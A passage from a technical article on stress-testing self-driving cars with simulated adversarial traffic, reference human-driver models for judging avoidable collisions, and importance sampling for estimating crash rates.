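| 63° | 0.89 | 0.45 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 81° | 0.99 | 0.16 | 98% | 96% | 98% |

The collision rate climbs steeply, but the weight is not the only thing that changes. Up to 27 degrees a collision costs the attacker one point, and above that it earns one. The jump between the second and third rows probably owes a good deal to this switch. In other settings the rise was less regular. On a motorway the rule-based car collided in 0, 0, 20, 12 and 80% of runs as the intensity increased, and at a merge in 0, 0, 8, 18 and 16%. (The percentages are all even numbers, which suggests 50 runs per setting, so the small dips may be chance.)

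These numbers cover only one side of the trade-off with plausibility, because Guo and colleagues did not measure how human the attacker's driving was at any level. They penalised unrealistic driving only when the attacker left the road. At the highest intensity, the attacker almost stops in the middle of the junction, in the tested car's path. Real drivers sometimes block junctions too, but the reward does not tie how often the attacker does this to how often it happens in real traffic. Hao and colleagues did measure naturalness, but they compared only two settings rather than five.

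Guo and colleagues propose raising the intensity until a car fails and treating that level as the car's limit. They judge the car with memory the most robust of the three, but it should rank last under their procedure, because it collided in 30% of runs at the mildest setting, where the other two hardly ever collided.

### How far is a harmless walk from a collision?

There are too few recordings of pedestrians to assign a reliable probability to each action. A York research project on colliding pedestrians doesn't use probabilities. It starts with a walk that ends harmlessly and looks for the smallest change to the path that would cause a collision.

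Suppose a pedestrian is 7 m from a car's path and walks towards it at 1.4 m/s, reaching it after 5 seconds. If the car clears that point after 4.5 seconds, the pedestrian only has to go 0.16 m/s faster to be hit, which anyone might do without noticing. If the car clears it after 3 seconds, the pedestrian would have to go 0.93 m/s faster, which means jogging. Neither walk ends in a collision as recorded, but the first is much closer to one.

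This simple calculation assumes that the car does not react. In a feedback test it does, so the tester has to rerun the scene for each altered path. A car that detects the faster walker and brakes will avoid a collision under larger changes, so the smallest change that causes a collision can also measure the car's safety margin. But the size of a change is only a rough guide to how likely it is. A half-metre sidestep into the road is the same size as one away from it, but people near traffic step away far more often.

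Few published tests use simulated pedestrians that learn to attack a mobile robot, and even fewer involve humanoids. If the attacker were rewarded for contact, as in tests of cars, it would succeed against good and bad robots alike, because a robot that moves at 1 m/s cannot get away from a person walking at 1.4 m/s. It would be more useful to reward contact only when the robot itself is moving towards the person, or to reward making the robot fall or freeze.

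### Attacks that a camera can see

All the attackers described so far are represented only by positions and speeds, which is enough for driving software that receives a list of nearby objects. An end-to-end driving system plans a path from camera images, so testing it requires images. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates these images for recorded street scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. It picks a background car in the scene and gives that car a new, aggressive path.

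The search for dangerous behaviour starts with a batch of ordinary driving paths, generated by a diffusion model trained on a large set of recorded trajectories. A simple physical model then converts each path into motion the simulated car could perform. A formula scores paths higher for close approaches to the tested car and lower for collisions or leaving the road. The software adds a little noise to the highest-scoring paths, the diffusion model turns them back into plausible driving, and the cycle repeats for several rounds.

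Xu, Li and colleagues penalise the attacker for collisions because they want the tested system to make the mistake. They also discard any scene in which the attacker touches something, or in which the tested car could not have stayed safe by keeping to its recorded path. Another network then renders the view from six cameras around the car. Each scene takes about 14 minutes on a server with four graphics cards, and rendering takes up nearly half of that time.

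Four end-to-end systems were tested on 156 of these scenes. Each percentage below is the share of moments at which the system's planned path would hit something, averaged over forecasts of one, two and three seconds. The middle column shows results for the original, harmless scenes, rendered in the same way.

| System | Original video | Original scenes, rendered | Aggressive scenes, rendered | Aggressive ÷ original, both rendered |
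|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% | 12 |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% | 19 |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% | 7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% | 10 |

Rendering alone makes every system slightly worse, so the fair comparison is between the two rendered sets, where the increase is still large. In one scene, a car in the right-hand lane overtakes, but UniAD forecasts a right turn and does not yield. Xu, Li and colleagues suspect that cars in that lane usually turned right in the training data. The systems also seem to share some weaknesses. Among the scenes in which one system failed at least once, each of the others failed in 45 to 85%.

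In this open-loop test, the system cannot correct a bad plan half a second later, so none of these figures is a crash rate. The attacker cannot adapt to the system's response either, and an attacker that reacts might be harder to escape.

### Does a high collision count show a weak robot?

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran AST on two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians. A car and a pedestrian coming within half a metre of each other counted as a failure. The search returned 25 failures, the most it could return. In all of them, the leading car had stopped well short of the crossing and a pedestrian moved right up to it, so better driving software could not have prevented them.

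Corso, Du and colleagues then gave larger rewards to failures whose paths were further from those already found. The search again returned 25 failures, but this time the pedestrian caused 15, the leading car braked too little in 4, and the second car followed too closely in 6. The cars ran the same software in both searches, but only the second search found failures that engineers could fix. Sorting failures by who could have avoided them requires rules about fault, which the team also tried building into the reward.

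The attacker's skill matters just as much. Guo and colleagues kept the tested car, the junction and the intensity the same and changed how the attacker learned. An attacker based on an older learning method hit the car in 6% of runs. A version of ExamPPO without attention, the part of the network that selects the relevant information about nearby cars, hit it in 42%, and the full version in 96%. In their tests at different intensities, the figure for what appears to be the same match between the full version and the PPO car is 44%, and Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference. The weakest attacker averaged only 1.4 m/s, and the tested car mostly drove on without interruption. On these figures, the same car could appear fairly safe or almost unable to avoid a collision, depending on the attacker.

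Collision counts are more useful for comparing robots that all face the same attack. VAD's planned paths hit something almost seven times as often as SparseDrive's in identical scenes, each of which had a safe way through, so the difference probably comes from the systems. To judge a single robot, a tester can put a model of a careful human driver in its place and compare the counts. If the attacker hits the robot in 92% of runs and the careful driver in 90%, the robot's count mostly reflects the attacker. A rate of only 10% for the careful driver would mean that the robot fails to avoid many collisions that a careful driver would avoid.

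## How can a tester tell an avoidable collision from an unavoidable one?

Comparing the robot's collision count with a careful driver's shows how much of the count comes from the attacker, but not which collisions the robot should have avoided. Engineers need to know that to decide what to fix. An attacker with enough freedom can hit any vehicle. If a simulated pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car cannot stop in time, because it needs 12 m even if it brakes at 8 m/s² immediately. Testers usually compare each collision with what a human driver could have done, using either data on how people avoid collisions or a model of a person doing it.

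### Grading cut-ins by human braking

The University of Michigan's Driver Licensing Test, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, grades each test case before the tested car drives it. The test covers 14 traffic situations. In one of them, another car cuts in ahead at constant speed, and the cases differ in the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds. For each case, the team calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision. They then compared this with how hard people braked in 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of traffic recordings.

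Suppose the tested car is travelling at 20 m/s when another car, travelling at a steady 14 m/s, moves into its lane ahead. If the gap is d metres, the required deceleration is 6²/(2d) m/s². The table sorts five such cut-ins into the Michigan levels.

| Gap at the cut-in | Braking needed | Recorded drivers who braked at least that hard | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0.2 m/s² | More than 80% | Trivial |
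| 15 m | 1.2 m/s² | 10 to 80% | Low |
| 8.5 m | 2.1 m/s² | 1 to 10% | Mid |
| 4 m | 4.5 m/s² | Under 1% | High |
| 2 m | 9.0 m/s² | None | Infeasible |

The percentage limits come from the Michigan team. The cases are placed in the table using four invented figures: 80% of drivers braked harder than 0.3 m/s², 10% harder than 2 m/s², 1% harder than 4 m/s², and none harder than 7 m/s².

The test draws its cases from the low, mid and high levels, and samples the high level most densely. The car drives each case three times, and a collision in any run fails the case. A failure in any of the 14 situations fails the whole test. Under these rules, a car that avoids a collision in 99.9% of runs would get through 200 cases, or 600 runs, only 55% of the time.

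The levels are based on recorded braking, which doesn't show how hard drivers could have braked. Most cut-ins need little braking, so few drivers brake hard, and an alert driver with good brakes might avoid a collision in some of the "infeasible" cases. The boundaries at the dangerous end are also based on little data, because the hardest 1% of the 11,701 cut-ins is only 117 events.

The simple formula in the example errs in the other direction because it assumes that the car brakes at once. With a half-second delay, the 4 m gap shrinks to 1 m and the braking needed rises from 4.5 to 18 m/s², more than any ordinary car can achieve. To judge whether a person could have avoided the collision, a tester has to include human reaction time.

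### An attentive driver in the same conflict

Waymo compares its software with a simulated human driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the company runs both through the same thousands of emergencies, each caused by somebody else. NIEON is never drunk or tired and never looks away, so it performs more consistently than any real driver.

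NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear:

response time = a + b × (T₂ − T₁)

T₁ is when the other road user starts to do something surprising, and T₂ is when that development ends. Waymo fitted the constants a and b to recordings of people who had their eyes on the road, but Kusano and colleagues do not publish the values. If a were 0.3 s and b were 0.5, a swerve that becomes obvious within 0.4 s would get a response after 0.5 s, and a drift that takes a full second would get one after 0.8 s. Choosing T₁ takes some judgement because, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out, real conflicts often have no clear moment at which to start timing.

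In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), once NIEON responds, its braking builds up at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². The simulator simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, then keeps the best outcome. Sideways acceleration is limited to 6.4 m/s².

In the earlier example of a cut-in at 8.5 m, if NIEON responds after 0.8 s, the gap shrinks by 4.8 m before it brakes and by another 3 m before the speeds match, so it avoids the other car by 0.7 m. If it responded after 1 s, it could not avoid the collision by braking alone. So a difference of 0.2 s determines whether a collision in this case counts against the tested car, and Waymo controls that difference through the constant a. It uses a smaller a for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the standard stricter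 where injuries are more likely.

Before opening its service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. It sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. Its software had to match or beat NIEON on the number of collisions and on the number likely to cause serious injury, both in each group and for vehicles and vulnerable road users overall, and Kusano and colleagues report that it did.

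Unavoidable cases do little harm in this comparison because they add the same number of collisions to both sides. But a group containing only unavoidable cases would be useless, since every driver would score the same. To guard against this, Waymo varies NIEON's response time and checks that NIEON's failure rate changes by a statistically significant amount. If it doesn't, Waymo adds more scenarios to the group.

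A car can pass a comparison of total collisions even if some of its collisions were avoidable. Suppose that in a group of 100 scenarios, the tested car and NIEON both crash in 20, only NIEON crashes in 8, and only the car crashes in 5. The car passes with 25 collisions to NIEON's 28, although NIEON would have avoided five of the car's collisions. Kusano and colleagues accept this because they consider it impractical to beat NIEON in every case, since NIEON is scored on the best of three manoeuvres, chosen after the fact, while a real driver has to pick one.

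Scanlon and colleagues applied the same comparison to reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They replaced the driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake with either the Waymo car or NIEON. The Waymo car ended up in an emergency in 16 cases. It avoided 12 of those collisions and removed 93% of the serious injury risk, while NIEON avoided 10 and removed 84%. A difference of two collisions could easily be chance, but the Waymo car had the lower injury risk in all six cases where NIEON crashed. Those six include all four of the Waymo car's collisions, so none of the four counts as avoidable under the reference-driver rule. Waymo staff wrote both studies and chose how quickly NIEON responds, so the results would be more convincing if an outside body set that response time.

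### The careful driver in UN rules

An outside standard exists for one kind of automated driving. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, and it includes models of a "careful and competent" driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, set out one of them, the Fuzzy Safety Model, in full. "Fuzzy" means that the model grades danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of declaring a situation safe or unsafe:

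danger = (d_safe − gap) / (d_safe − d_unsafe), limited to the range 0 to 1

The model calculates two such grades. The first, P, is precautionary and covers the possibility that the car in front brakes hard. If v is the tested car's speed and w the other car's, its limits are

d_safe = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7)

Here 0.75 s is the reaction time, 4 m/s² is comfortable braking, 6 m/s² is the hardest braking the model uses, and 7 m/s² is the assumed maximum for the other car. For this grade, the model first subtracts a standstill distance of 2 m from the gap.

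The second grade, C, measures the danger of a collision if both cars carry on as they are. For a car that is closing in at a steady speed, the limits are

d_safe = 0.75(v − w) + (v − w)²/(2 × 4)

d_unsafe = 0.75(v − w) + (v − w)²/(2 × 6)

The driver brakes at 4P m/s² when C is zero and at (4 + 2C) m/s² otherwise. Braking starts after 0.75 s and builds up at 12.65 m/s³.

In the example with speeds of 20 and 14 m/s, a car that cuts in 40 m ahead gives P = 0.8 and C = 0, so the model brakes at 3.2 m/s². This is cautious, because braking at 0.5 m/s² would prevent a collision if the other car held its speed. If the car cuts in 8.5 m ahead, P is 1, and C rises from a third to 1 before the brakes respond. The model then brakes at up to 6 m/s², but it needs about 8.9 m in all, so it hits the other car at roughly 8 km/h. NIEON, with a response time of 0.8 s, avoided the same collision. It reacts slightly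 later than the UN driver but brakes harder and reaches full braking faster.

A braking rule for lane keeping can't show whether a collision at a junction was avoidable. In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as Regulation No. 185. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date, while Autonomous Vehicle International expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption. The rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026), and manufacturers have to show that their virtual tests are credible. To show that a vehicle meets the human-driver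 standard in city traffic, a manufacturer needs a reference driver who can also handle turning cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

### CARS, an attacker judged by the UN driver

A reference driver can also help a tester judge the attacker. Xiao and colleagues built an attacker called CARS and reran each of its collisions. They kept the attacker's path unchanged but let the UN driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, control the tested car's speed. If the UN driver avoided the collision, they attributed it to the tested car.

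CARS can change attackers during a run. At every step, a classifier scores all nearby cars on 13 features, such as distance, closing speed and direction of travel. A car takes over as attacker once it has had the highest score for five steps in a row. Such switches occurred in 12 to 16% of runs. A diffusion model drives the attacker, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that the attacker approaches the tested car steadily and hits it.

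Xiao and colleagues compared CARS with three other attackers on nuScenes. STRIVE and SafeSim use learned traffic models, and Bezier-CAT follows a geometric rule for intercepting the tested car. The last column gives the share of time steps in which the attacker accelerated, braked or turned beyond set physical limits.

| Attacker | Collisions that the UN driver avoids | Time steps beyond physical limits |
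|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 30 of about 410 (7%) | 36% |
| Bezier-CAT | 121 of about 570 (21%) | 73% |
| SafeSim | 13 of 29 (45%) | 13% |
| CARS | 362 of 408 (89%) | 0.04% |

A tester who counted only collisions would rank Bezier-CAT first, but would learn nothing about the tested car from most of its collisions. SafeSim's percentage is uncertain because it comes from only 29 collisions, but CARS is clearly ahead of SafeSim.

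Xiao and colleagues describe responsibility as part of how CARS generates its attacks, but the reward has no term for the reference driver, so the attacker earns the same bonus for an unavoidable collision as for an avoidable one. CARS's good result probably comes from its gentle driving. Its peak acceleration averaged 2.3 m/s², compared with 28.9 for Bezier-CAT, and a slow approach gives the other driver time to react. A tester could reward responsibility directly by giving the bonus only for collisions that the reference driver avoids, but this would require a second simulation for every collision in training. Challenger partly addresses the problem by discarding scenes with no safe way through.

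The 89% also depends on the choice of reference. It falls to 80% with a Japanese model of a careful driver and rises to 97% with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances. All three references avoid the collision in 74% of the cases, and in 2% none does. In the rest, the verdict depends on which reference the tester picked.

Xiao and colleagues argue that 89% is a lower limit on the share of collisions that are avoidable. The UN driver only brakes, so steering might still avoid a collision that it cannot prevent. This would help explain why the share it can prevent drops to 76% on Chinese motorways and 58% at a German roundabout, where cars approach from the side.

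However, two features of the replay could make the figure too high. The attacker's path is fixed, so it cannot adjust when the UN driver slows down, whereas it would against a real opponent. The replay formula also subtracts the UN driver's braking from the tested car's recorded speed, which may already include some braking. If the tested car had slowed at 3 m/s² and the UN driver's braking adds 6 m/s², the replayed car slows at 9 m/s², well beyond the UN driver's limit.

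The UN driver would have needed no more than comfortable braking to avoid 129 of the 362 collisions attributed to the tested car. Those 129 are an obvious place for engineers to start, but they are not evidence about commercial vehicles, because the tested car ran a research planner. Every agent in the study was a vehicle, and Xiao and colleagues note that pedestrians and cyclists would need their own physical limits and rules of responsibility. A humanoid in a crowd would need its own too, with a careful pedestrian as the reference instead of a driver.

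### Does the filter hide poor anticipation?

A collision may be unavoidable only because the car drove carelessly beforehand. Suppose a car passes a parked van at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead. If the NIEON model took over at that speed with a response time of 0.8 s, it would hit the pedestrian at about 46 km/h, so the test counts the collision as unavoidable. A driver who had slowed to 30 km/h beside the van would have stopped 3 m short of the pedestrian.

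The objection applies to Waymo's test, because NIEON does everything the Waymo car did before the emergency, including travelling at the same speed. In one of the Chandler crashes, this gave NIEON a higher injury risk than the original driver, who had been travelling slightly more slowly. The UN driver in the CARS study has the same limitation, since it follows the tested car's path and starts at the same speed.

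The comparison with NIEON covers emergency braking and swerving, but it leaves out a large part of driving. In the Chandler study, 36 of the crashes that the Waymo car faced as the responding driver were potentially avoidable. The car prevented 20 of them by ordinary means, such as keeping to the speed limit or slowing early, and only 12 by emergency braking or swerving.

Scanlon and colleagues reply that the separation is deliberate. If the NIEON model also set its own speed on the approach, a good result could come from fast reactions or from early caution, and engineers could not tell which. They say anticipation needs its own reference model. Kusano and colleagues add that Waymo uses this test alongside others, including simulated drives through ordinary recorded traffic. This is a reasonable defence as long as somebody also measures how often the car gets into emergencies. A car that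 has half as many collisions per emergency but gets into three times as many emergencies will have 50% more collisions overall.

One of Waymo's results shows why both numbers matter. A new software version braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians, where the old one had braked lightly and passed close by. The new version had more simulated collisions, but measured against NIEON the increase was a single collision, because the new approach also changed when NIEON began to react. Waymo kept the new behaviour, which engineers judged more cautious after examining the scenes, rather than on the basis of the comparison.

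A second reply is to give the reference driver control earlier. Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON called Reference Driver (ReD), which it says can also model how a competent driver stays out of conflicts. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind it. The model predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle and checks whether its current plan still leads to a preferred outcome, such as making progress, avoiding a collision and keeping a safe distance. Each sign that the plan is failing adds to a running total, and when the total passes a threshold, the model makes a new plan. The simulation therefore produces the response time, and nobody has to mark T₁ and T₂ by hand.

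Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three situations: a car in front braking, an oncoming car crossing into the lane, and a car failing to give way at a junction. They set the parameters by hand on the first two and left them unchanged for the third, so the third is a fair test of whether the model generalises. But all three situations begin with another driver's sudden mistake, so they are better evidence for the model's emergency reactions than for its anticipation.

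Anticipation also needs a limit. Schumann and colleagues found that if their model considered every physically possible movement of other cars, it would treat each car in the next lane as about to swerve and would take needless evasive action. They therefore made it assume that other people follow the rules until there is evidence that they don't. Similarly, if the reference driver slowed to 30 km/h beside every parked van, many more collisions would count as avoidable, but few people drive like that. Testers could set a fair speed from recordings of careful drivers passing parked vans, much as the Michigan levels come from recorded cut-ins.

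## Can dangerous encounters be made frequent without distorting the crash rate?

Knowing which collisions a careful driver would have avoided helps engineers decide what to fix, but it doesn't show how often the car would crash on the road. To estimate that rate, a tester can run the car in naturalistic traffic and count crashes. An estimate accurate to within 30% (at 90% confidence) takes about 30 crashes, so a car that crashes once in six million short drives needs about 190 million drives. *Importance sampling*, which makes dangerous behaviour more frequent and then reweights the results, can reach the same precision with far fewer drives.

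### Weighting each crash

Let x stand for one complete run, meaning the starting state and every action of the background agents. P(x) is its probability in natural traffic, and I(x) is 1 if the tested car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate is the expected value of I:

rate = the sum of I(x) × P(x) over all possible runs

Multiplying and dividing each term by the same number q(x) changes nothing, provided q(x) is not zero:

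rate = the sum of I(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

Now let q(x) be the probability of the same run in an altered test. The sum is then an expected value over runs of the altered test, and the tester can estimate it by doing n of those runs and averaging:

rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of I(xᵢ) × w(xᵢ), with w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

The weight w is the *likelihood ratio*. If a run is 1,000 times as likely in the altered test as in real traffic, a crash in that run counts as a thousandth of a crash.

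Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one in 100,000 natural runs, and the tested car crashes in a fifth of these cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 2 in a million runs. The tester then makes the cut-in 1,000 times as common.

| | Natural traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a dangerous cut-in | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected cut-ins in 100,000 runs | 1 | 1,000 |
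| Expected crashes in 100,000 runs | 0.2 | 200 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.001 |
| Estimated crash rate | Usually 0 | 200 × 0.001 / 100,000 = 2 in a million |

In natural traffic, 100,000 runs will most likely contain no crash, and a single crash would make the estimated crash rate five times too high. The tester would need 100 million natural runs to see 200 crashes.

### How the weights can fail

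Suppose the same car has a second weakness. The car in front brakes very hard in one of every 100,000 natural runs, and the tested car hits it in a tenth of those cases. This raises the true crash rate from 2 to 3 in a million. If the altered test never includes hard braking, the estimate still settles at 2 in a million, and more runs only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. To avoid this, q(x) must be above zero for every run that can occur naturally and end in a crash.

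Meeting that condition is not always enough. If hard braking stays in the altered test but becomes 1,000 times rarer than in real traffic, each crash it causes has a weight of 1,000. In 9,999 out of 10,000 assessments of 100,000 runs each, the tester will see no such crash and will report a crash rate of about 2 in a million. In the remaining assessment, a single such crash will push the estimate to about 1 in 100. Nearly every assessment is therefore a third too low, even though the average over all of them is exactly right.

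Weights also become extreme when a tester makes small changes to many actions, because a run's weight is the product of one factor per car per time step. Suppose 20 cars each act 100 times, and each factor is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The average weight is still 1, but a typical run has a weight of about 0.00004, and a few runs with enormous weights dominate the estimate. If the tester changes only five actions, every weight lies between 0.59 and 1.61.

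The best possible altered test would contain only runs that end in a crash, sampled in proportion to their natural probabilities. Every crash would then have the same weight, equal to the crash rate, so a single run would give the exact rate. Nobody can build this test without already knowing which runs end in a crash, but a rough model of the tested car can help predict which ones are likely to.

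### Normal drivers, except at critical moments

In 2021, Feng and colleagues used such a model to build the *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*, or NADE. Its background cars normally draw their actions from the frequency tables made from Michigan recordings. At each step, the software looks for a car that could endanger the tested car. If it finds one, only that car draws its next action from altered probabilities. Changing one car at a time still allows for many serious crashes, since crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries on US roads in 2018.

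To choose the car and the action, the software needs an estimate of the tested car's chance of crashing after each possible action. The tested car is a black box, so the software uses a *surrogate model*, a simple stand-in for it. Feng and colleagues built theirs from the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, a standard rule for changing lanes. For one car following another, they used reinforcement learning to calculate the surrogate's chance of crashing at every combination of speed, gap and speed difference, which took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For lane changes, the software lists what the two cars might do in the next step, selects the combinations that leave one following the other, and looks up the chance of a crash in each.

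The *criticality* of an action combines how often drivers take it with how dangerous it is:

V(u|s) = P(u|s) × P(crash | s, u)

Adding up V over all the actions open to a car gives the car's total, C(s). The car with the highest total becomes the attacker for that step, as long as the total exceeds a threshold, which can be zero. Its altered probabilities are

q(u|s) = ε × P(u|s) + (1 − ε) × V(u|s) / C(s)

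The attacker behaves like an ordinary driver with probability ε, and otherwise chooses each dangerous action with probability proportional to its criticality. The example below shows a car directly ahead of the tested car, with invented probabilities and ε set to 0.5.

| Action of the car ahead | Natural probability | Surrogate's chance of crashing | Altered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
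| Brake at 4 m/s² | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.334 | 0.003 |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.172 | 0.058 |
| Anything else | 0.989 | 0 | 0.494 | 2 |

Hard braking becomes over 300 times as common, but every natural action remains possible. The ordinary share ε also keeps any action from becoming rarer than ε times its natural frequency, so each critical moment can multiply the weight by at most 1/ε, or 2 in this example.

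As the bottom row shows, if the tested car crashes after an action that the surrogate predicted would be harmless, that crash has a weight of 2 instead of 0.003, so it counts as much as nearly 670 of the crashes the surrogate predicted. Such crashes should be rare if the surrogate resembles the tested car, but they can dominate the estimate if it doesn't.

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars on 400 m motorway drives. One drove by much the same formulas as the surrogate, and the other had learned by reinforcement learning. NADE changed only about 1.6% of the actions of nearby cars, or one or two actions per drive. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 87,400 drives with NADE instead of 43.9 million with natural testing for the first car, and 23,200 instead of 141 million for the second. On 500 processor cores, testing the second car took 65 hours with natural testing and less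 than 20 seconds with NADE.

### Learning how often to attack

NADE controls its attacker with a handcrafted rule and estimates danger only a short way ahead. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used a neural network to set the probability of the attacker's dangerous manoeuvre. The criticality measure still selects the attacker and the manoeuvre. The network takes the positions and speeds of the cars as input and outputs a probability from 0.001 to 0.999. The attacker's other actions share the remaining probability in their natural proportions, so none of them disappears from the test.

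Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with this task because almost nothing that happens in traffic affects whether the car crashes. *Dense reinforcement learning* removes uncritical states from training, which are those where the tested car's chance of crashing is the same whatever the background cars do next. Making one action more probable in such a state makes others less probable, and since they all lead to the same chance of a crash, the average effect is zero and the state adds only noise to the training signal. The method links each critical state directly to the next one, so that the outcome of a run is credited to the decisions that affected it.

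The software estimates whether a crash could occur within a short time, such as one second, and drops the uncritical states, in which it could not. Feng and colleagues first tried the method on a simpler goal, making the eight nearest cars cause as many crashes as possible. The method discarded 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same settings but all of the data, made no progress. In one crash found by dense learning, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second car changed lanes into the gap this left. Dense learning skips the 28 uncritical steps between the two manoeuvres and connects the second directly to the first.

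To estimate a crash rate, the network needs a different goal, because an attacker that maximises crashes can give them wildly unequal weights. Feng and colleagues derived the reward from the variance of the estimate. For a single run of the altered test, this variance is

variance = (expected value of I × w²) − rate²

The tested car and the natural traffic fix the rate, so training can reduce only the first part. The matching reward is

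r(x) = −I(x) × w(x) × w_b(x)

where w is the run's weight under the network's current policy and w_b its weight under the policy that collected the data. A run without a crash scores zero. If w_b is 0.1, a crash with w = 0.001 costs the network 0.0001, while one with w = 2 costs it 0.2. The network can lower the cost by making the actions that led to the crash more probable, which also reduces the crash's weight.

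If the network collected its own training data, it could also avoid the penalty in this reward by no longer producing the crashes that are hardest to estimate. Feng and colleagues prevent this with *off-policy* learning, in which a separate, fixed policy collects the data. That policy uses the dangerous manoeuvre with probability 0.01 at critical moments, regardless of how the network changes. When they let the network collect its own data, the raw crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate of the car's crash rate was too low.

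### 91,000 drives instead of 190 million

On a two-lane motorway, estimating a simulated car's crash rate to within 30% took 9.1 × 10⁴ drives on average in the trained environment, compared with 1.9 × 10⁸ in natural traffic. The table shows how this reduction varies with the length of the drive and the type of road.

| Test | Drives in natural traffic | Drives in trained environment | Times fewer |
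|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Motorway, three lanes, 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 |
| Motorway, three lanes, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Motorway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,800 | 2,400 |

The 25 km drive is the most realistic length, close to an average American commute, but it is also where the trained environment reduces test driving the least. The car has to cover 45,000 km in that environment, compared with more than 42 million km in natural traffic.

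In Feng and colleagues' 400 m drives, the car crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of the natural drives and 3.21 × 10⁻³ of the altered ones. Crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of drives needed fell by a factor of only 2,100, so raw crash frequency exaggerates how much time a test saves. If every crash had the same weight, 30 crashes would be enough in either kind of traffic, and the altered test would need about 9,400 drives. It needed 91,000 drives and nearly 300 crashes because a few heavily weighted crashes contributed much more to the estimate than the rest.

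After weighting, the results also matched natural traffic in crash types, speed differences at impact and near-miss distances, within the precision of the experiment. Without retraining, the same environment gave an accurate crash rate for a second simulated car, and did so about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic. These checks are stronger than agreement on the total alone, because too many rear-end crashes could have offset too few sideswipes.

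### A real car among virtual ones

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car in this traffic. They used a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two Michigan test tracks: a 4 km motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility and the streets of Mcity. The other cars existed only in a simulator. The Lincoln sent its position by radio to the simulator, which moved the virtual cars in response and sent their positions back with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The Lincoln physically braked and steered, but hitting a virtual car did no damage.

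The crash-rate estimate reached the 30% precision target after about 156 tests on the motorway and 117 at Mcity. In natural traffic, the same precision would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests, over 100,000 times as many. The Lincoln must have hit a virtual car in at least a fifth of the Mcity tests for the estimate to reach that precision so soon.

The trials show that the method works with a physical car, but they don't provide a realistic crash rate for the Lincoln. Even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university team, so Feng and colleagues replaced the detailed traffic with a simpler version based on the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, with added randomness. The 100,000-fold reduction applies to that simpler traffic. The driving software received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the trials did not test whether it could detect other cars using the Lincoln's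 sensors.

### Unbiased compared with what?

Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that their expected value equals the crash rate in the simulated natural traffic rather than in real traffic. Any error in the traffic model therefore carries over in full. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimated rate of crashes caused by those cut-ins will be half the true rate, however many drives the tester runs.

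One easily identified error is that the Michigan tables leave out braking harder than 4 m/s². Such braking has a natural probability of zero in the model, so importance sampling would give it no weight even if the attacker could use it.

Uncertainty in the rarest actions is harder to notice because the simulation's confidence interval doesn't include it. The weight of a crash depends on the natural probabilities of the actions that caused it, which are usually the rarest entries in the tables. If the recordings contain an action only four times, its estimated probability has a random error of about 50%, which carries over to the weight of every crash that starts with that action. An interval of plus or minus 30% applies only to the crash rate in the model, so the uncertainty about the rate on real roads can be much larger.

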